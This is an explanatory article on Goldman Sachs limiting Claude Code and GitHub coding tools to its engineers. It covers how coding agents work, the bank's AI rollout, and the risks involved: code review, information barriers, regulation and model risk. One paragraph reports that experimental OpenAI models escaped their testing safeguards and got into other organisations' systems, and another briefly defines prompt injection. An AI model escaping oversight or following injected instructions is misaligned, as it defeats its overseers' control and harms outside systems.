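# Goldman Sachs's decision to limit Claude Code to its engineers

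## What Goldman Sachs decided and what is known about it

In October 2026 Goldman Sachs stopped letting most of its staff use two products for writing software with AI, Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub. The bank's engineers can still use both. Traders and bankers had been using them for months, and as recently as July the chief information officer, Marco Argenti, had praised what such staff were building with AI.

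Bloomberg News reported the change on 2 November. KIberblick's *Goldman Sachs* (2026), a German commentary on the decision, gives the headline as "Goldman Restricts Traders and Bankers From Using Some AI Tools". Goldman has published neither the new guidance nor the review behind it, so almost everything public about the decision comes from Bloomberg's story, which the Indian broadcaster NDTV republished in full. Bloomberg's reporters described the change in the context of banks' wider concerns about AI tools, which include cybersecurity risk, cost and productivity. It is still unclear how much each of these concerns influenced Goldman.

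Bloomberg calls the second product only "GitHub", which is imprecise. GitHub is mainly a service where programmers store code and track changes to it, and it would be odd for a bank to worry about traders doing that. Bloomberg probably meant GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that writes code, which Microsoft also sells. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *Goldman Sachs запретил трейдерам и банкирам пользоваться инструментами для программирования ИИ* (2026), took Copilot to be the product, while the trade publication PYMNTS wrote more cautiously of "GitHub coding tools". Goldman's engineers already had Copilot in 2025, according to Finextra's *Goldman adopts measured approach to roll out of AI*.

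Whether the rule lets someone use Claude Code depends on their job. Traders at a bank like Goldman buy and sell shares, bonds and other securities, largely for clients such as investment funds, and manage the holdings (their "positions") that this trading leaves the bank with. Bankers advise companies on mergers and help them raise money, and much of what they produce is documents, presentations and financial models in spreadsheets. Engineers build and run the bank's software. "Strats" is Goldman's term for employees whose work Bloomberg describes as a mix of trading, quantitative research and software engineering. For example, a strat might write the program that calculates what an option is worth, which a trader then uses to quote a price.

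### How a coding agent works

Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI program that reads files and writes, runs and corrects code on a person's instructions. Anthropic's technical guide, *How Claude Code works*, describes a three-phase loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. A language model chooses each step based on the result of the last one, and a single request can lead to dozens of steps.

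Suppose a trader wants a list every morning of clients who sold far more of a stock the day before than they usually do. The trader has a folder with a month of daily trade files and types the request in plain English. The work might then go like this:

1. **Read.** The agent lists the folder, opens a few of the files and finds the columns for client, stock, date and quantity.
2. **Plan.** It breaks the job up: load every file, add up each client's sales by stock and by day, work out the monthly average, and flag anyone who sold more than double that average.
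3. **Write.** It saves a short program that does these things.
4. **Run.** It starts the program on the trader's computer. The program stops with an error, because one file has its dates in a different format.
5. **Check.** It reads the error message, changes the program to accept both formats and runs it again. This time a list comes out.

The last two steps can repeat many times without the trader doing anything. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Code*, describes the same cycle for professional developers, in which the agent reads the errors when tests fail, fixes the code and reruns the tests until they pass.

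The trader in this example may look only at the list and never at the program. People call this vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI, often without reading the resulting code. It works well for mistakes that stop a program, but less well when the program keeps running. Suppose a client sells 10,000 shares on an average day, and yesterday sold 10,000 and cancelled an order to sell another 15,000. A program that counts cancelled orders as sales will record 25,000 shares sold and put the client on the list, without showing an error message. The agent may catch this if it compares its totals with another record, or if someone has told it how the files mark cancellations. Otherwise the trader has to notice the mistake.

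A chat assistant can write the same program, but without tools it can only respond with text, according to Anthropic's guide. With tools, a model can also edit files, run commands and connect to outside services. Using a chat assistant without tools, the trader would have to copy the code out, save it, run it, and paste the error message back in. These steps are a nuisance, but at each one a person decides whether to go on.

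An agent's access depends on who is running it. Claude Code can work with files in the folder where it is started, and with files elsewhere if the user permits it. It can also use the command line, where people type instructions to a computer, and Anthropic says it can run any command there that the user could. In the manual setting, the agent needs the user's approval before it edits a file or runs a command. In the automatic setting, now the usual starting point, a second program screens most actions and blocks the risky ones, so the user gets fewer questions. Companies can enforce such settings for everyone. The software also copies each file before editing it so that the user can undo the change, but it cannot undo other changes this way, such as one to a database on another machine. It is not public which of these settings Goldman used for its traders and bankers.

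The guide also helps explain why traders, in Bloomberg's account, used a coding tool to produce text and graphics. Anthropic built Claude Code for programming but recommends it for anything a person can do from the command line, such as writing documents and researching a topic. A second guide, Anthropic's *Overview*, adds that Claude Code can pull in data from other workplace programs and run jobs on a schedule, such as every morning. For a trader, it is more like a general office assistant with access to the computer than a programming tool.

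### What the document, the spokesperson and the unnamed people each support

Bloomberg had three kinds of source, and they carry different weight.

Bloomberg's reporters saw the guidance, which limits the tools to engineers under an October update. This is the best-supported fact in the story. Goldman's spokesperson did not dispute the rule and in effect explained it.

Two unnamed people supplied much of the rest. One, whom Bloomberg describes as familiar with the matter, said that traders had used the tools to speed up following what clients were buying and selling, modeling changes in the market and in positions, and creating written and graphic content. The same person is the only source for the claim that the rule frustrated some traders, and Bloomberg does not report how many were frustrated or how much time the tools had saved them. Bloomberg is less specific about bankers. It cites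 Argenti's remark that staff such as traders and bankers had developed solutions with AI tools and passed them to engineers to improve, but it describes no solution that a banker made. ixbt.com reports that both bankers and traders used the tools to monitor trading flows and create content, whereas Bloomberg attributes those uses to traders.

The other unnamed person told Bloomberg that the rule does not apply to strats, many of whom work alongside traders. If that is correct, the rule would separate people who write software as part of their job from people who don't, rather than the technology department from the trading floor. That fits the rest of what we know, but it is an inference from one sentence by one person.

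The only named source on the bank's reasons is Nick Carcaterra, a Goldman spokesperson. Carcaterra said Goldman makes certain AI tools available to staff to find out where in the firm they are most useful. After a period of experiment in which it weighs "a variety of factors including productivity and risk management", the bank gives the tools to the people best suited to use them for the long term, according to the spokesperson.

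On this account, the months of open access were a trial, and the bank acted on the result when it ended. PYMNTS instead describes the same events as a reversal of the earlier rollout. The known facts fit both descriptions. Knowing whether staff were aware at the time that their access was temporary would help decide between them, but that is not public either. Carcaterra's statement is also very general and does not mention Claude Code, any finding on productivity or any specific risk. The word "including" leaves the list of factors open, so cost may have been one of them, though the statement does not mention it.

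Commentators have suggested possible reasons for the limit. KIberblick, drawing on the trade site Techstrong, lists concerns about unreviewed code and the protection of confidential information, including the information barriers that keep deal secrets from staff who could trade on them. These are sensible guesses about what would worry a bank, but Goldman has confirmed none of them.

### Who lost access, and what they still have

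Goldman has about 12,000 engineers. Argenti gave that figure to Bloomberg, and Fortune (2026) also used it in a May article on how the bank measures its use of AI. State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026) puts the whole workforce at roughly 47,000, so about a quarter of the staff are engineers and some 35,000 are not.

The number of people who lost Claude Code is unknown, but it is below 35,000 and could be far lower. The 35,000 figure includes lawyers, accountants, compliance officers and many others who may never have had it or wanted it. An unknown number of strats must also be subtracted, unless Goldman already counts them as engineers, which is unclear. State of AI says that thousands of employees without engineering training had been running such software, but it gives no source for the number, and Bloomberg's story has no such figure.

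Those people still have the GS AI Assistant, Goldman's in-house chat assistant. It draws on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and according to State of AI it remains open to the whole firm. When the bank launched it across its divisions in June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it ran inside Goldman's firewall to keep sensitive data from leaking, and that its uses would include coding help, translation and summaries of long documents. KIberblick wrote, without giving a source, that the affected teams have no internal substitute and are working more slowly again. The claim that they have no substitute looks too strong, because a chat assistant is a decent replacement for an agent when drafting a note to a client, though a poor one when working through a month of trade files.

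The assistant includes Anthropic's models, so traders can still use them, except in Hong Kong, where the bank restricted the use of Claude earlier in the year. What traders have lost is the ability to have the models act on the computer. It is unclear from the public accounts whether a trader may still ask the assistant for a program and then run it by hand.

### What Goldman has not disclosed

Bloomberg reported that Goldman acted after reviewing productivity and risk concerns, but the bank has not said what it measured, over what period, or for how many people. This is the largest gap in what is known about the decision. From the public record, the review could have found either that traders gained little from the tools or that they gained a lot but at too much risk. Those findings would call for quite different responses from another bank.

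Goldman has not said whether something went wrong, and no public report attributes the decision to a data leak, a trading loss or a faulty program. This is only weak evidence that there was no incident, because banks seldom publicize small internal failures, but any claim that an incident forced the decision is speculation.

Several practical matters are open too:

- Whether a trader or banker with a good reason can apply for an exception. The strats are the only one reported.
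- How long the rule will last. Carcaterra spoke of the long term, with no date for another look.
- What happens to the programs that traders and bankers have already made, and who looks after them now.
- Whether the rule covers similar products. Goldman's engineers have also had Gemini Code Assist, Google's counterpart to Copilot, and Bloomberg named only two tools. State of AI takes the rule to cover outside companies' agents that write and run code by themselves, which is plausible but goes further than Bloomberg's text.

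As of early December 2026, there is no public report that Goldman has loosened, widened or withdrawn the rule. The closest related news is a Reuters story of 23 November, published in Business Standard as *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). It reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were limiting what their AI agents could reach, after experimental OpenAI models had escaped their testing safeguards and got into other organizations' systems. Those limits cover what the banks' own internally developed agents may access, while Goldman's rule covers which employees may use a product the bank buys. The two could share a cause, but nothing yet reported connects them.

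### Goldman's role in Anthropic's share sale

While it was restricting Claude Code, Goldman was also helping Anthropic sell shares to the public for the first time. It was a lead underwriter, one of the banks that organize such a sale, gather orders from investors and take a fee. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed at $83 a share and raised about $93.5 billion before fees, with Goldman and Morgan Stanley as lead managers. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives a lower figure of $81.3 billion, which was still a record. That figure matches the sale without the 147 million extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy.

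State of AI noted that Goldman's bankers would be marketing a company whose coding agent most of them could no longer use. This awkward coincidence is very weak evidence of Goldman's motive, because it fits opposite explanations. Goldman may have looked closely at Anthropic while preparing the sale and seen something it disliked. Or it may have been reluctant to slight its client's best-known product while fees were at stake, and acted only because its worries were serious. Nobody has produced a fact that favors either explanation.

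The timing does not support the suspicion that Goldman restricted Claude Code because it had lost faith in Anthropic. *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs as IPO underwriters* (Do, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already chosen Goldman by early June. In July, Argenti was still publicly praising vibe coding by traders and bankers. The rule's scope also counts against this explanation, since the rule applies to a Microsoft product too and lets some 12,000 engineers keep using Claude Code.

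## How Goldman gave its staff AI tools before the restriction

Goldman was cautious with generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code on request) from the beginning. In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the bank blocked its staff from using it. Forbes México's *Goldman Sachs está utilizando IA para escribir código*, from March of that year, lists Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo among the banks with similar blocks, which it attributes to standard limits on outside companies' software. JPMorgan had banned ChatGPT a few days earlier. Reports at the time attributed that ban to concern about confidential financial information reaching the chatbot, and mentioned no particular incident.

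Within weeks, while ChatGPT was off limits at the bank, Argenti told CNBC that some of Goldman's developers were using generative AI to write and test code. He called this a proof of concept, a small trial of whether an idea works, and said the tool had written up to 40% of the code in some cases.

### One platform for all generative AI

By June 2024 the ban was part of a general policy. Goldman ran all its generative AI through one internal system, the GS AI Platform, and restricted the technology everywhere else. According to Mint's *Goldman Sachs deploys its first generative AI tool across the firm*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, employees and programs could reach outside models only through the platform. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (through Microsoft), Google's Gemini, and open-source models such as Meta's Llama. The bank's own controls on the platform were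 meant to stop a model from showing people data they had no right to see.

Argenti admitted that he had to push back against colleagues who wanted to move faster, and that the ChatGPT ban caused some frustration. But he thought the delay was worthwhile, because each new application could reuse the safety features of the last one, and developers now built applications in weeks instead of months. Traders expressed similar frustration in 2026 when they lost access to Claude Code.

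Employees' access to AI tools already depended on their jobs. The first generative AI tool that Goldman Sachs rolled out widely was for writing code and went to thousands of developers. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2024) reported in *Goldman Sachs CIO says AI tools may offer superhuman productivity* that the developers had GitHub Copilot. Outside the technology department, only selected employees could query the models directly. Developers were building an assistant that would search public and internal documents for investment bankers.

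### A chat assistant for everyone and agents for developers

Goldman launched the GS AI Assistant, which runs on the platform, in June 2025. In a memo to staff seen by Gizmodo, Argenti called it the first generative AI tool for the whole company. Earlier tools had gone to particular groups, such as a translation tool for internal teams. Before the launch, more than 10,000 employees had used the assistant in a trial for over a year, according to Fortune.

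Staff readily adopted the tool, sending it more than a million prompts a month on average, according to American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper*, from June 2026. A million prompts a month is about one per working day for each of 47,000 people.

The developers meanwhile moved on to agents in July 2025, when Goldman began a trial of Devin, a coding agent from the startup Cognition. That month Argenti interviewed Cognition's Russell Kaplan for the bank's talk series, in *The Future of Software Engineering* (Goldman Sachs, 2025). Kaplan contrasted agents with the earlier copilots, which only suggest completions as a programmer writes code.

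Argenti spoke of deploying hundreds of copies of Devin at first and perhaps thousands later, according to Quartz's *Goldman Sachs just hired its first AI coder*. He thought they might raise productivity three or four times as much as earlier assistants had. Devin was to work under human supervision on routine jobs that engineers dislike, such as updating old code. *Goldman Sachs doesn't have to hire a $180,000 software engineer* (Fore, 2025) presented Devin as a new employee in a "hybrid workforce" of people and AI.

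American Banker was still calling the Devin project a pilot eleven months later. But in March 2026 Argenti said that every developer at the bank had AI agents, and he named Devin, Claude Code and Copilot.

### How coding spread beyond the developers in 2026

In February 2026 it emerged that Goldman was developing agents based on Anthropic's Claude for trade accounting and client onboarding. Trade accounting means recording what the bank has bought and sold and making the records agree. Client onboarding covers the checks a bank makes before it takes on a new customer. Anthropic's engineers worked on site, and Argenti later explained that he preferred to deal directly with the people who make a fast-changing product. The agents were for work outside software, but specialists built them for other staff to use, as with the 2024 document assistant for bankers, so an accountant who works with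 one does not need Claude Code.

The first public hint of looser access to AI tools came on 30 March, when Argenti appeared on Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots. In *Goldman CIO Marco Argenti on the Warp-Speed Improvements in AI*, he told Weisenthal and Alloway (2026) that people had started coming to him with "a perfectly working application" after a spare hour or two in the week. He said simple programs had become so cheap to build that the bank needed to buy fewer of them, and it had already ended some contracts with software companies.

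Argenti did not say who these people were, so his description doesn't establish that traders had Claude Code. He gave two examples. One was moving old programs to the cloud in a matter of hours, which is engineers' work. The other was a travel assistant that checks a person's calendar and rebooks delayed flights. Someone built it during a meeting they were not paying attention to, and that person could have had any job. Argenti listed the coding agents as developers' tools.

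The same interview shows that Goldman was still firmly committed to its central platform. The hosts asked whether staff could run OpenClaw, an agent that works continuously, carries out tasks on a schedule and can rewrite its own instructions. Argenti said the bank did not use it and was adding some of those features to its own agent platform instead. He said the GS AI Platform had taken almost two years to build and was not the work of "some random vibe coders". He added that the GS AI Assistant could write code for anyone, but that the bank's computers would not run a finished program that had not gone through its approval process. This partly explains what traders can still do with the assistant, but he did not discuss short scripts or spreadsheet macros, which may not need the same approval.

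By May, Argenti's view was that employees were moving from PowerPoint slides to working prototypes, as if they could 3D print software (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Goldman Sachs' tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn't useful*).

In a July interview, Argenti praised vibe coding by traders and bankers. NDTV's *Goldman Sachs Restricts AI Coding Tools For Traders, Bankers* covers the interview in only two sentences. *Goldman Sachs запретил трейдерам и банкирам пользоваться инструментами для программирования ИИ* also includes staff in asset management, the business that invests clients' money, and says they handed engineers quick prototypes that still needed proper development.

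In Argenti's account, a trader who wants a morning list of heavy sellers builds a rough program to show what the list should look like, and an engineer then makes it dependable. Bloomberg's unnamed source, however, described traders using the tools in their daily work. A trader can use a rough program for that as soon as it is finished, and so may see little reason to wait for an engineer. The number of these programs that reached an engineer is unknown.

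It is also not public when traders and bankers first got access. Bloomberg says only that the access lasted for months. Hermes (2026), in *Four Months of Vibe Coding*, calls it a four-month experiment, but that counts from Argenti's interview to Bloomberg's story. Staff must have been using the tools before the interview, since Argenti praised the results in it. He had presented them as developers' tools in March, so a reasonable guess is that access widened in the spring of 2026.

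Goldman's executives sounded just as keen on AI in the month of the restriction. On 8 October Kevin Sneader, who runs the bank's business in Asia outside Japan, told a conference in Singapore that young recruits now manage AI agents from their first day. NDTV's *'AI Will Erase Middle Management'* quotes him calling the agents a "virtual army".

*Goldman's Marco Argenti* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Argenti spoke in Turin the next day and divided Goldman's adoption of AI into three waves. The first was the developers, whom he described as people who like to try new things. In the second, the bank reviews its processes and asks whether each step should exist at all, aiming to run large processes from end to end without a person. The third, which he said was just emerging, uses AI to make money as well as to save it. None of these waves consists of traders and bankers writing their own software,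 although some of that work might count towards the third. Argenti may have spoken before or after the new guidance, which Bloomberg dates only to October, so his remarks can't be taken as an announcement of it.

### The Hong Kong restrictions

Goldman had already stopped some of its staff from using an Anthropic product that year. In April, The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says* reported that bankers in Hong Kong could no longer use Claude through the internal platform. The Financial Times first reported this, citing four people. According to finews.asia's *Goldman Sachs Restricts AI Usage in Hong Kong*, they said that staff there had been unable to use Claude directly or through the bank's own systems for several weeks.

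The reported reason was legal. After consulting Anthropic and reading its contract with the company strictly, Goldman concluded that its employees in Hong Kong should not use any Anthropic products. Hong Kong is not on Anthropic's list of places where Claude is officially available, as teiss noted. finews.asia connected the step to growing tension between the United States and China, which may well be why such lists matter. But staff in Hong Kong kept Gemini and ChatGPT, according to Private Banker International, so the bank was evidently not worried about American AI there in general.

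JPMorgan reportedly followed in June by removing Claude from its list of approved tools in Hong Kong. The report comes from Hermes, a blog written in the voice of an AI program, which gives no specific source for it, so it needs better confirmation. Hermes says both banks' steps were based on geography and contract, unlike Goldman's October rule, which is based on employees' roles.

Goldman restricted access by location in April and by job in October. An engineer in Hong Kong lost Claude Code and everything else from Anthropic in April, regardless of training or seniority, but may still use the GitHub tools. A trader in New York lost both coding tools in October but can still put questions to Claude through the GS AI Assistant. The trader would regain access to the coding tools by moving to an engineering job, but not by moving to London. The April restriction is therefore almost no evidence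 of whether Goldman thought traders should be coding.

### A trial that ended or a change of mind

Goldman's spokesperson described the months of open access as a period of experiment, which is believable given how the bank has introduced other AI tools. It tried AI coding with some developers in 2023 before giving a tool to thousands of them in 2024, and it tested the GS AI Assistant on more than 10,000 people before opening it to everyone. It was still calling Devin a pilot after most of a year. Letting traders and bankers try Claude Code for a while would have been normal practice. Argenti's praise in July does little to weaken this account, since an executive can be pleased with a trial while it is still running, and he described engineers as finishing the work anyway.

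The bank's account is less convincing on how the experiment ended. The 2023 coding tool and the assistant both went to more people after their trials, but this time most participants lost the tools. This is less unusual than it looks, because trials can fail and companies rarely announce the ones that do. Still, no public statement from before November describes the traders' access as temporary. In March, Argenti had said that this was "not the age of experimentation anymore", though he was talking about AI in general and had started with developers.

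PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* and NDTV Profit's *Why Goldman Sachs Cut Thousands Of Employees' Access To Claude Code* both present the rule as a change of mind. The NDTV Profit article calls it a shift from an earlier push for wider use. A change of mind explains the dates better than a plan to withdraw the tools in the autumn. If Goldman had such a plan, it was careless to have its technology chief advertise the results in July. A change of mind would also explain why the rule surprised traders. But both outlets relied on Bloomberg's report, and neither cites a memo or announcement that began a push for wider use. The evidence for such a push is mostly Argenti's enthusiasm, which does not establish that it was Goldman's policy.

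There is also nothing public from between July and October that explains why Goldman would have changed its mind. What Sneader and Argenti were saying in October is inconsistent with a general loss of faith in AI. If Goldman did change its mind, it was only about who should have a coding agent.

Goldman may have been running a trial and also have changed its mind, so the two accounts can both be partly true. It may have opened the tools to more staff without a fixed plan, liked the first results, then looked more closely and decided against it. The dates show fairly clearly that the October rule returned the bank to its earlier practice. Since 2023 it had given coding tools to developers and let most other staff use AI through its own platform, and the months in which traders and bankers had Claude Code were the exception. The earlier practice does not explain why Goldman made that exception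 in 2026, or why it ended it so soon after praising the results.

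## The case for keeping coding agents with engineers

Goldman gave two reasons for the restriction, productivity and risk management, but explained neither. Any fuller argument for the rule is therefore a reconstruction, and the bank may have reasoned differently.

The best argument is about risk. A program can be wrong without looking wrong, so a bank relies on a series of checks before people start using it. Traders and bankers mostly work outside the checks that engineers work within, and a coding agent lets them write and run a program that no colleague sees. This would be a problem even if traders were careful and Claude wrote code as well as a person does, and researchers have also measured flaws in AI-written code.

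### Goldman's checks on code

In March 2026, the hosts of Odd Lots asked Argenti in *Goldman CIO Marco Argenti on the Warp-Speed Improvements in AI* how a regulated bank can use AI models that are largely black boxes. He replied that banks have used neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, for more than a decade. Nobody could fully explain those either, so banks limited what the programs could do and put controls around them.

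Argenti said that when an AI writes code, it can't approve its own work. Like Goldman's developers, it can only publish a pull request, a proposed change that shows colleagues which lines the author wants to add or remove. Someone more senior then reads and approves it. Argenti called this "sort of a zero trust model", because the bank does not assume that a junior developer makes fewer mistakes than an AI.

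Approved code then enters the deployment pipeline, which automatically turns it into a working program and runs security and technology-risk checks before anyone uses it. The finished program also needs a digital signature that a computer can verify. Goldman's computers block unsigned programs, and staff can install only software from the bank's own app store.

The remaining control is an ID that determines which files and systems an agent can open. Every agent on Goldman's platform needs one, and Argenti compared it to a badge.

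Argenti is responsible for these controls, so he had good reason to describe them favorably. He didn't say how long reviewers spend on a change or how often they reject one. But the checks are standard practice at large software companies, and his description is plausible.

### What a trader's script may miss

In the earlier example, the trader's script for the morning list of heavy sellers wrongly counts cancelled orders as sales. If an engineer were building this list for the whole trading desk, two checks might catch the mistake. A reviewer who knows the trade files might see the line in the pull request that adds up the orders and ask what happens to cancelled ones. The pipeline might also run the program on a small file with a known answer, such as one sale of 10,000 and one cancelled order of 15,000, and reject the program if it returned 25,000. Either check could fail, because the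 reviewer may be in a hurry and the test exists only if somebody thought of cancellations.

The agent can save the script in a folder on the trader's own computer and run it there. Because nobody has proposed a change to the bank's shared software, no senior colleague reads the script and the pipeline doesn't test it.

The signature check may not help either. Argenti was talking about executables, which are programs in a form the computer runs directly. A script in Python, a common language for data work, is a text file that another program, the interpreter, runs line by line. If Goldman has approved the interpreter, the computer may run the script without checking the script itself for a signature. The same could be true of a macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet. Companies can restrict scripts and macros too, and Goldman may well do so. But Bloomberg's unnamed source said traders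 used the tools to monitor client flows and model positions, which probably required running some of the agents' code.

The identity check is the one a trader's script would most likely meet. An agent with the trader's access can open only what the trader can, but that includes confidential client orders. This access matters if the agent misunderstands a request or follows a prompt injection, which is text planted in a document that an AI mistakes for instructions.

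The harm a faulty script does depends on what people use it for. If the morning list is wrong, the trader may phone a client about a sale that never happened, which is embarrassing but does little harm. A script that undercounts the desk's own holdings is worse, because the trader may then buy too little protection against a fall in price. Colleagues may also copy a useful script without knowing what its author left out, and the author may have moved to another bank by the time the trade files change format.

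Argenti made a comparison that fits this kind of trouble, though he was explaining why a bank should not rush like a startup and did not mention traders. He said that he and the host could sit in an airliner's cockpit and feel fine for hours while the autopilot flew, until a storm disconnected it and they realized they needed a pilot.

The argument is weakest here because Goldman has not said publicly how it ran these tools for its traders. The bank may have kept them in an isolated environment, recorded every step and given the agents read-only access to data. Argenti said in July that engineers took over at least some of what traders and bankers made. Those programs probably went through the usual checks eventually, and if most of them did, the rule prevented much less risk than the argument implies.

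### Information barriers

An investment bank regularly has information that would move share prices. Its bankers may be advising one company on a secret plan to buy another while its traders deal in both companies' shares. The Securities Exchange Act requires American brokers to maintain and enforce written policies against the misuse of such information, and banks mainly use information barriers to prevent it.

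Goldman divides its staff into a private side, which handles confidential deal information, and a public side, which doesn't. Argenti said someone on the public side has no access to the private side's files or folders and can't even know what is there. The same barrier is attached to each person's account and every agent's badge. The same AI model can therefore retrieve different documents for two people.

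Access controls work well when someone opens a file, but it is harder to control what happens to a copy afterwards. Suppose a banker asks a coding agent for a program that tracks her deals, and the agent saves the result in a folder that some traders can open. The agent has stayed within its permissions, because the banker may read the deal files and write to that folder. But the copy has the folder's permissions, which are looser than those of the original files. Bankers can make this mistake by hand too, but when an agent does the work, saving the file may be one step among dozens, and the banker may never check it. When an engineer builds the tracker, a reviewer can see in the code where the output goes.

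There is no public evidence that anything like this happened at Goldman, and the example concerns bankers more than traders. If leaks across the barrier were Goldman's main worry, a rule for private-side staff alone would have dealt with much of it.

### Supervising staff and keeping records

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American brokers, requires each firm to have a supervisory system that suits its business. Its rules are the same whatever technology a firm uses. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, describes several risks of AI agents. An agent may act without a person's approval or go beyond what its user intended. It may store or disclose sensitive data, and its many steps can make an outcome hard to trace. A general-purpose agent may know too little about the industry to do specialized work well.

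FINRA suggests that firms consider how to track what agents do, how to monitor which systems they reach, and where a person should have to step in. It also suggests logging prompts and outputs and recording the model version used. These suggestions are not binding. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA's Greg Ruppert later listed software development agents among the types that firms are beginning to explore, adding that the list creates no new legal requirements.

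Existing supervisory requirements are already demanding. A manager on a trading desk knows how to supervise trades and messages to clients, but may not know how to supervise a program. An engineering manager does that every day, with a record of who changed what and who approved it. If a trader's script goes wrong and an examiner asks who was responsible, the firm needs to be able to name a person, even if Claude wrote the script. According to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, FINRA's technology chief, Steve Randich, said at a Bloomberg conference in New York that firms' supervisory duties "don't change because of AI" and that having accountable people will matter more as agents become more autonomous.

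Brokers must also keep records of their business communications. *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025) explains that AI-written text may count as correspondence or as a communication to retail or institutional clients, depending on who receives it, and that each category has its own rules on review and retention. Goldman's traders used the coding tools partly to create written content. If any of it went to clients, the bank had to be able to retrieve it later. This is easier when everyone uses one chat assistant on a central platform than when an agent writes files on many separate computers, although firms can collect logs from agents too.

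The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, addressed the same questions in the month of Goldman's decision, when it published its examination priorities for the coming year on 23 October 2026. Examiners will assess whether firms' use of AI fits their existing supervisory duties and review how firms control access to data and prevent its loss, according to the National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026). They will also look at how firms monitor AI in trading and back-office work, according to the same publication's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine* (2026). No public source connects Goldman's rule to these examinations, and the new guidance may have come out before the priorities did.

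These rules make the firm answerable for what a trader does with a coding agent, though none of them prohibits a trader from using one. A firm can handle that by supervising more people or, more simply, by giving the tool to fewer.

### When a script becomes a model

Banks also have to manage the risk that a model is wrong or someone misuses it. In March, Argenti described a standard routine in which the bank keeps an inventory of its models, sorts them by how much damage an error could do, and sets controls to match.

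American regulators have since loosened their guidance on the subject. On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced the text that had applied since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) presents the change as the result of 15 years of supervisory experience. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which Goldman exceeds many times over. It contains no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticize a bank for departing from it, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

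The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic in spreadsheets and software that only follows fixed rules. They also leave out generative and agentic AI, which they call novel and rapidly evolving, but plan to ask banks for information about it. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that banks must now work out how to handle agentic AI on their own.

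The guidance therefore doesn't cover Claude Code itself, but it may cover a program that someone makes with it. The morning list only adds and compares, so it is almost certainly not a model. If the trader then asks which of these clients are likely to sell again today, the agent may well answer by fitting a statistical formula to past trades, and the script would then contain a model. The trader has no particular reason to notice this or report it for the inventory, but a strat, who builds models for a living, probably would do both.

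This supports limiting the tools to people who can recognize a model, but regulators are not forcing Goldman to do so. They loosened their guidance in April, and the bank restricted the tools in October.

### The London Whale spreadsheet

Banks had this problem before AI, because staff outside the technology department have long made spreadsheets and small programs for their own work, a practice banks call end-user computing. Argenti compared AI to Microsoft Excel, which may have started with accounting but which people now use to build entire applications.

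The best-known failure of such a tool was at JPMorgan. In January 2012 the bank's chief investment office held a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will fail to pay their debts. Market participants nicknamed the trader behind it the London Whale. The position took the office over its Value at Risk limit four days in a row, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a teaching case. Value at Risk is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but the worst days. On 30 January the office switched to a new way of calculating it, and the figure appeared to fall by half. JPMorgan later found that the office had implemented the new model incorrectly, and went back to the old one. The position lost about $6 billion.

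JPMorgan published its own report on the losses in January 2013. Dear Analyst's *Breaking down an Excel error that led to a $6.2B loss* (2020) quotes an appendix of that report, where the bank describes an error in calculating relative changes in hazard rates. A hazard rate estimates how likely a company is to default over a short period, given that it has not done so yet. The model's designer meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum.

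Suppose a rate rises from 2% to 3%. The change is 1 and the average is 2.5, while the sum is 5:

- Intended: (3 − 2) ÷ 2.5 = 0.4
- In the spreadsheet: (3 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.2

The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the spreadsheet halved every movement. Value at Risk depends on how much prices and rates move. If a portfolio's value depends only on this rate, halving the rate's movements makes the portfolio look half as risky as it is. The investment office's real portfolio was more complicated, and JPMorgan could not establish exactly how much the error had lowered total Value at Risk.

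An answer of 0.2 looks reasonable and would not trigger an error message in Excel. A single test with the rates 2 and 3 would have exposed the mistake, but staff ran the calculation by hand instead. ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013) says that the bank's Model Review Group called the process "error prone" and that the 2013 report criticized people for pasting in data without enough quality control. A coding agent would remove some of this risk by reading data files directly and leaving a program that someone else can inspect. But it would also let people build much larger tools than they could manage in a spreadsheet, and a wrong formula in Python does as much damage as one in Excel.

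The JPMorgan episode is a poor argument for Goldman's rule, which sorts staff by job. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that JPMorgan put only part of the blame on the spreadsheet. The traders and their managers also disregarded several other warnings about risk in the same months. The model's designer was a quantitative specialist, who at Goldman would probably be a strat and still have Claude Code. The episode does support testing any calculation that a bank relies on, whoever made it.

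### Whether engineers understand the code they approve

Engineers with coding agents can also approve code they have not understood. An engineer may skim what the agent wrote and send it on, and the senior reviewer may assume the engineer read it. Argenti wants developers to produce more, and in March he spoke of having 120% or 130% of earlier capacity. If output rises by 30% and reviewers have no extra hours, they can spend about 23% less time on each change.

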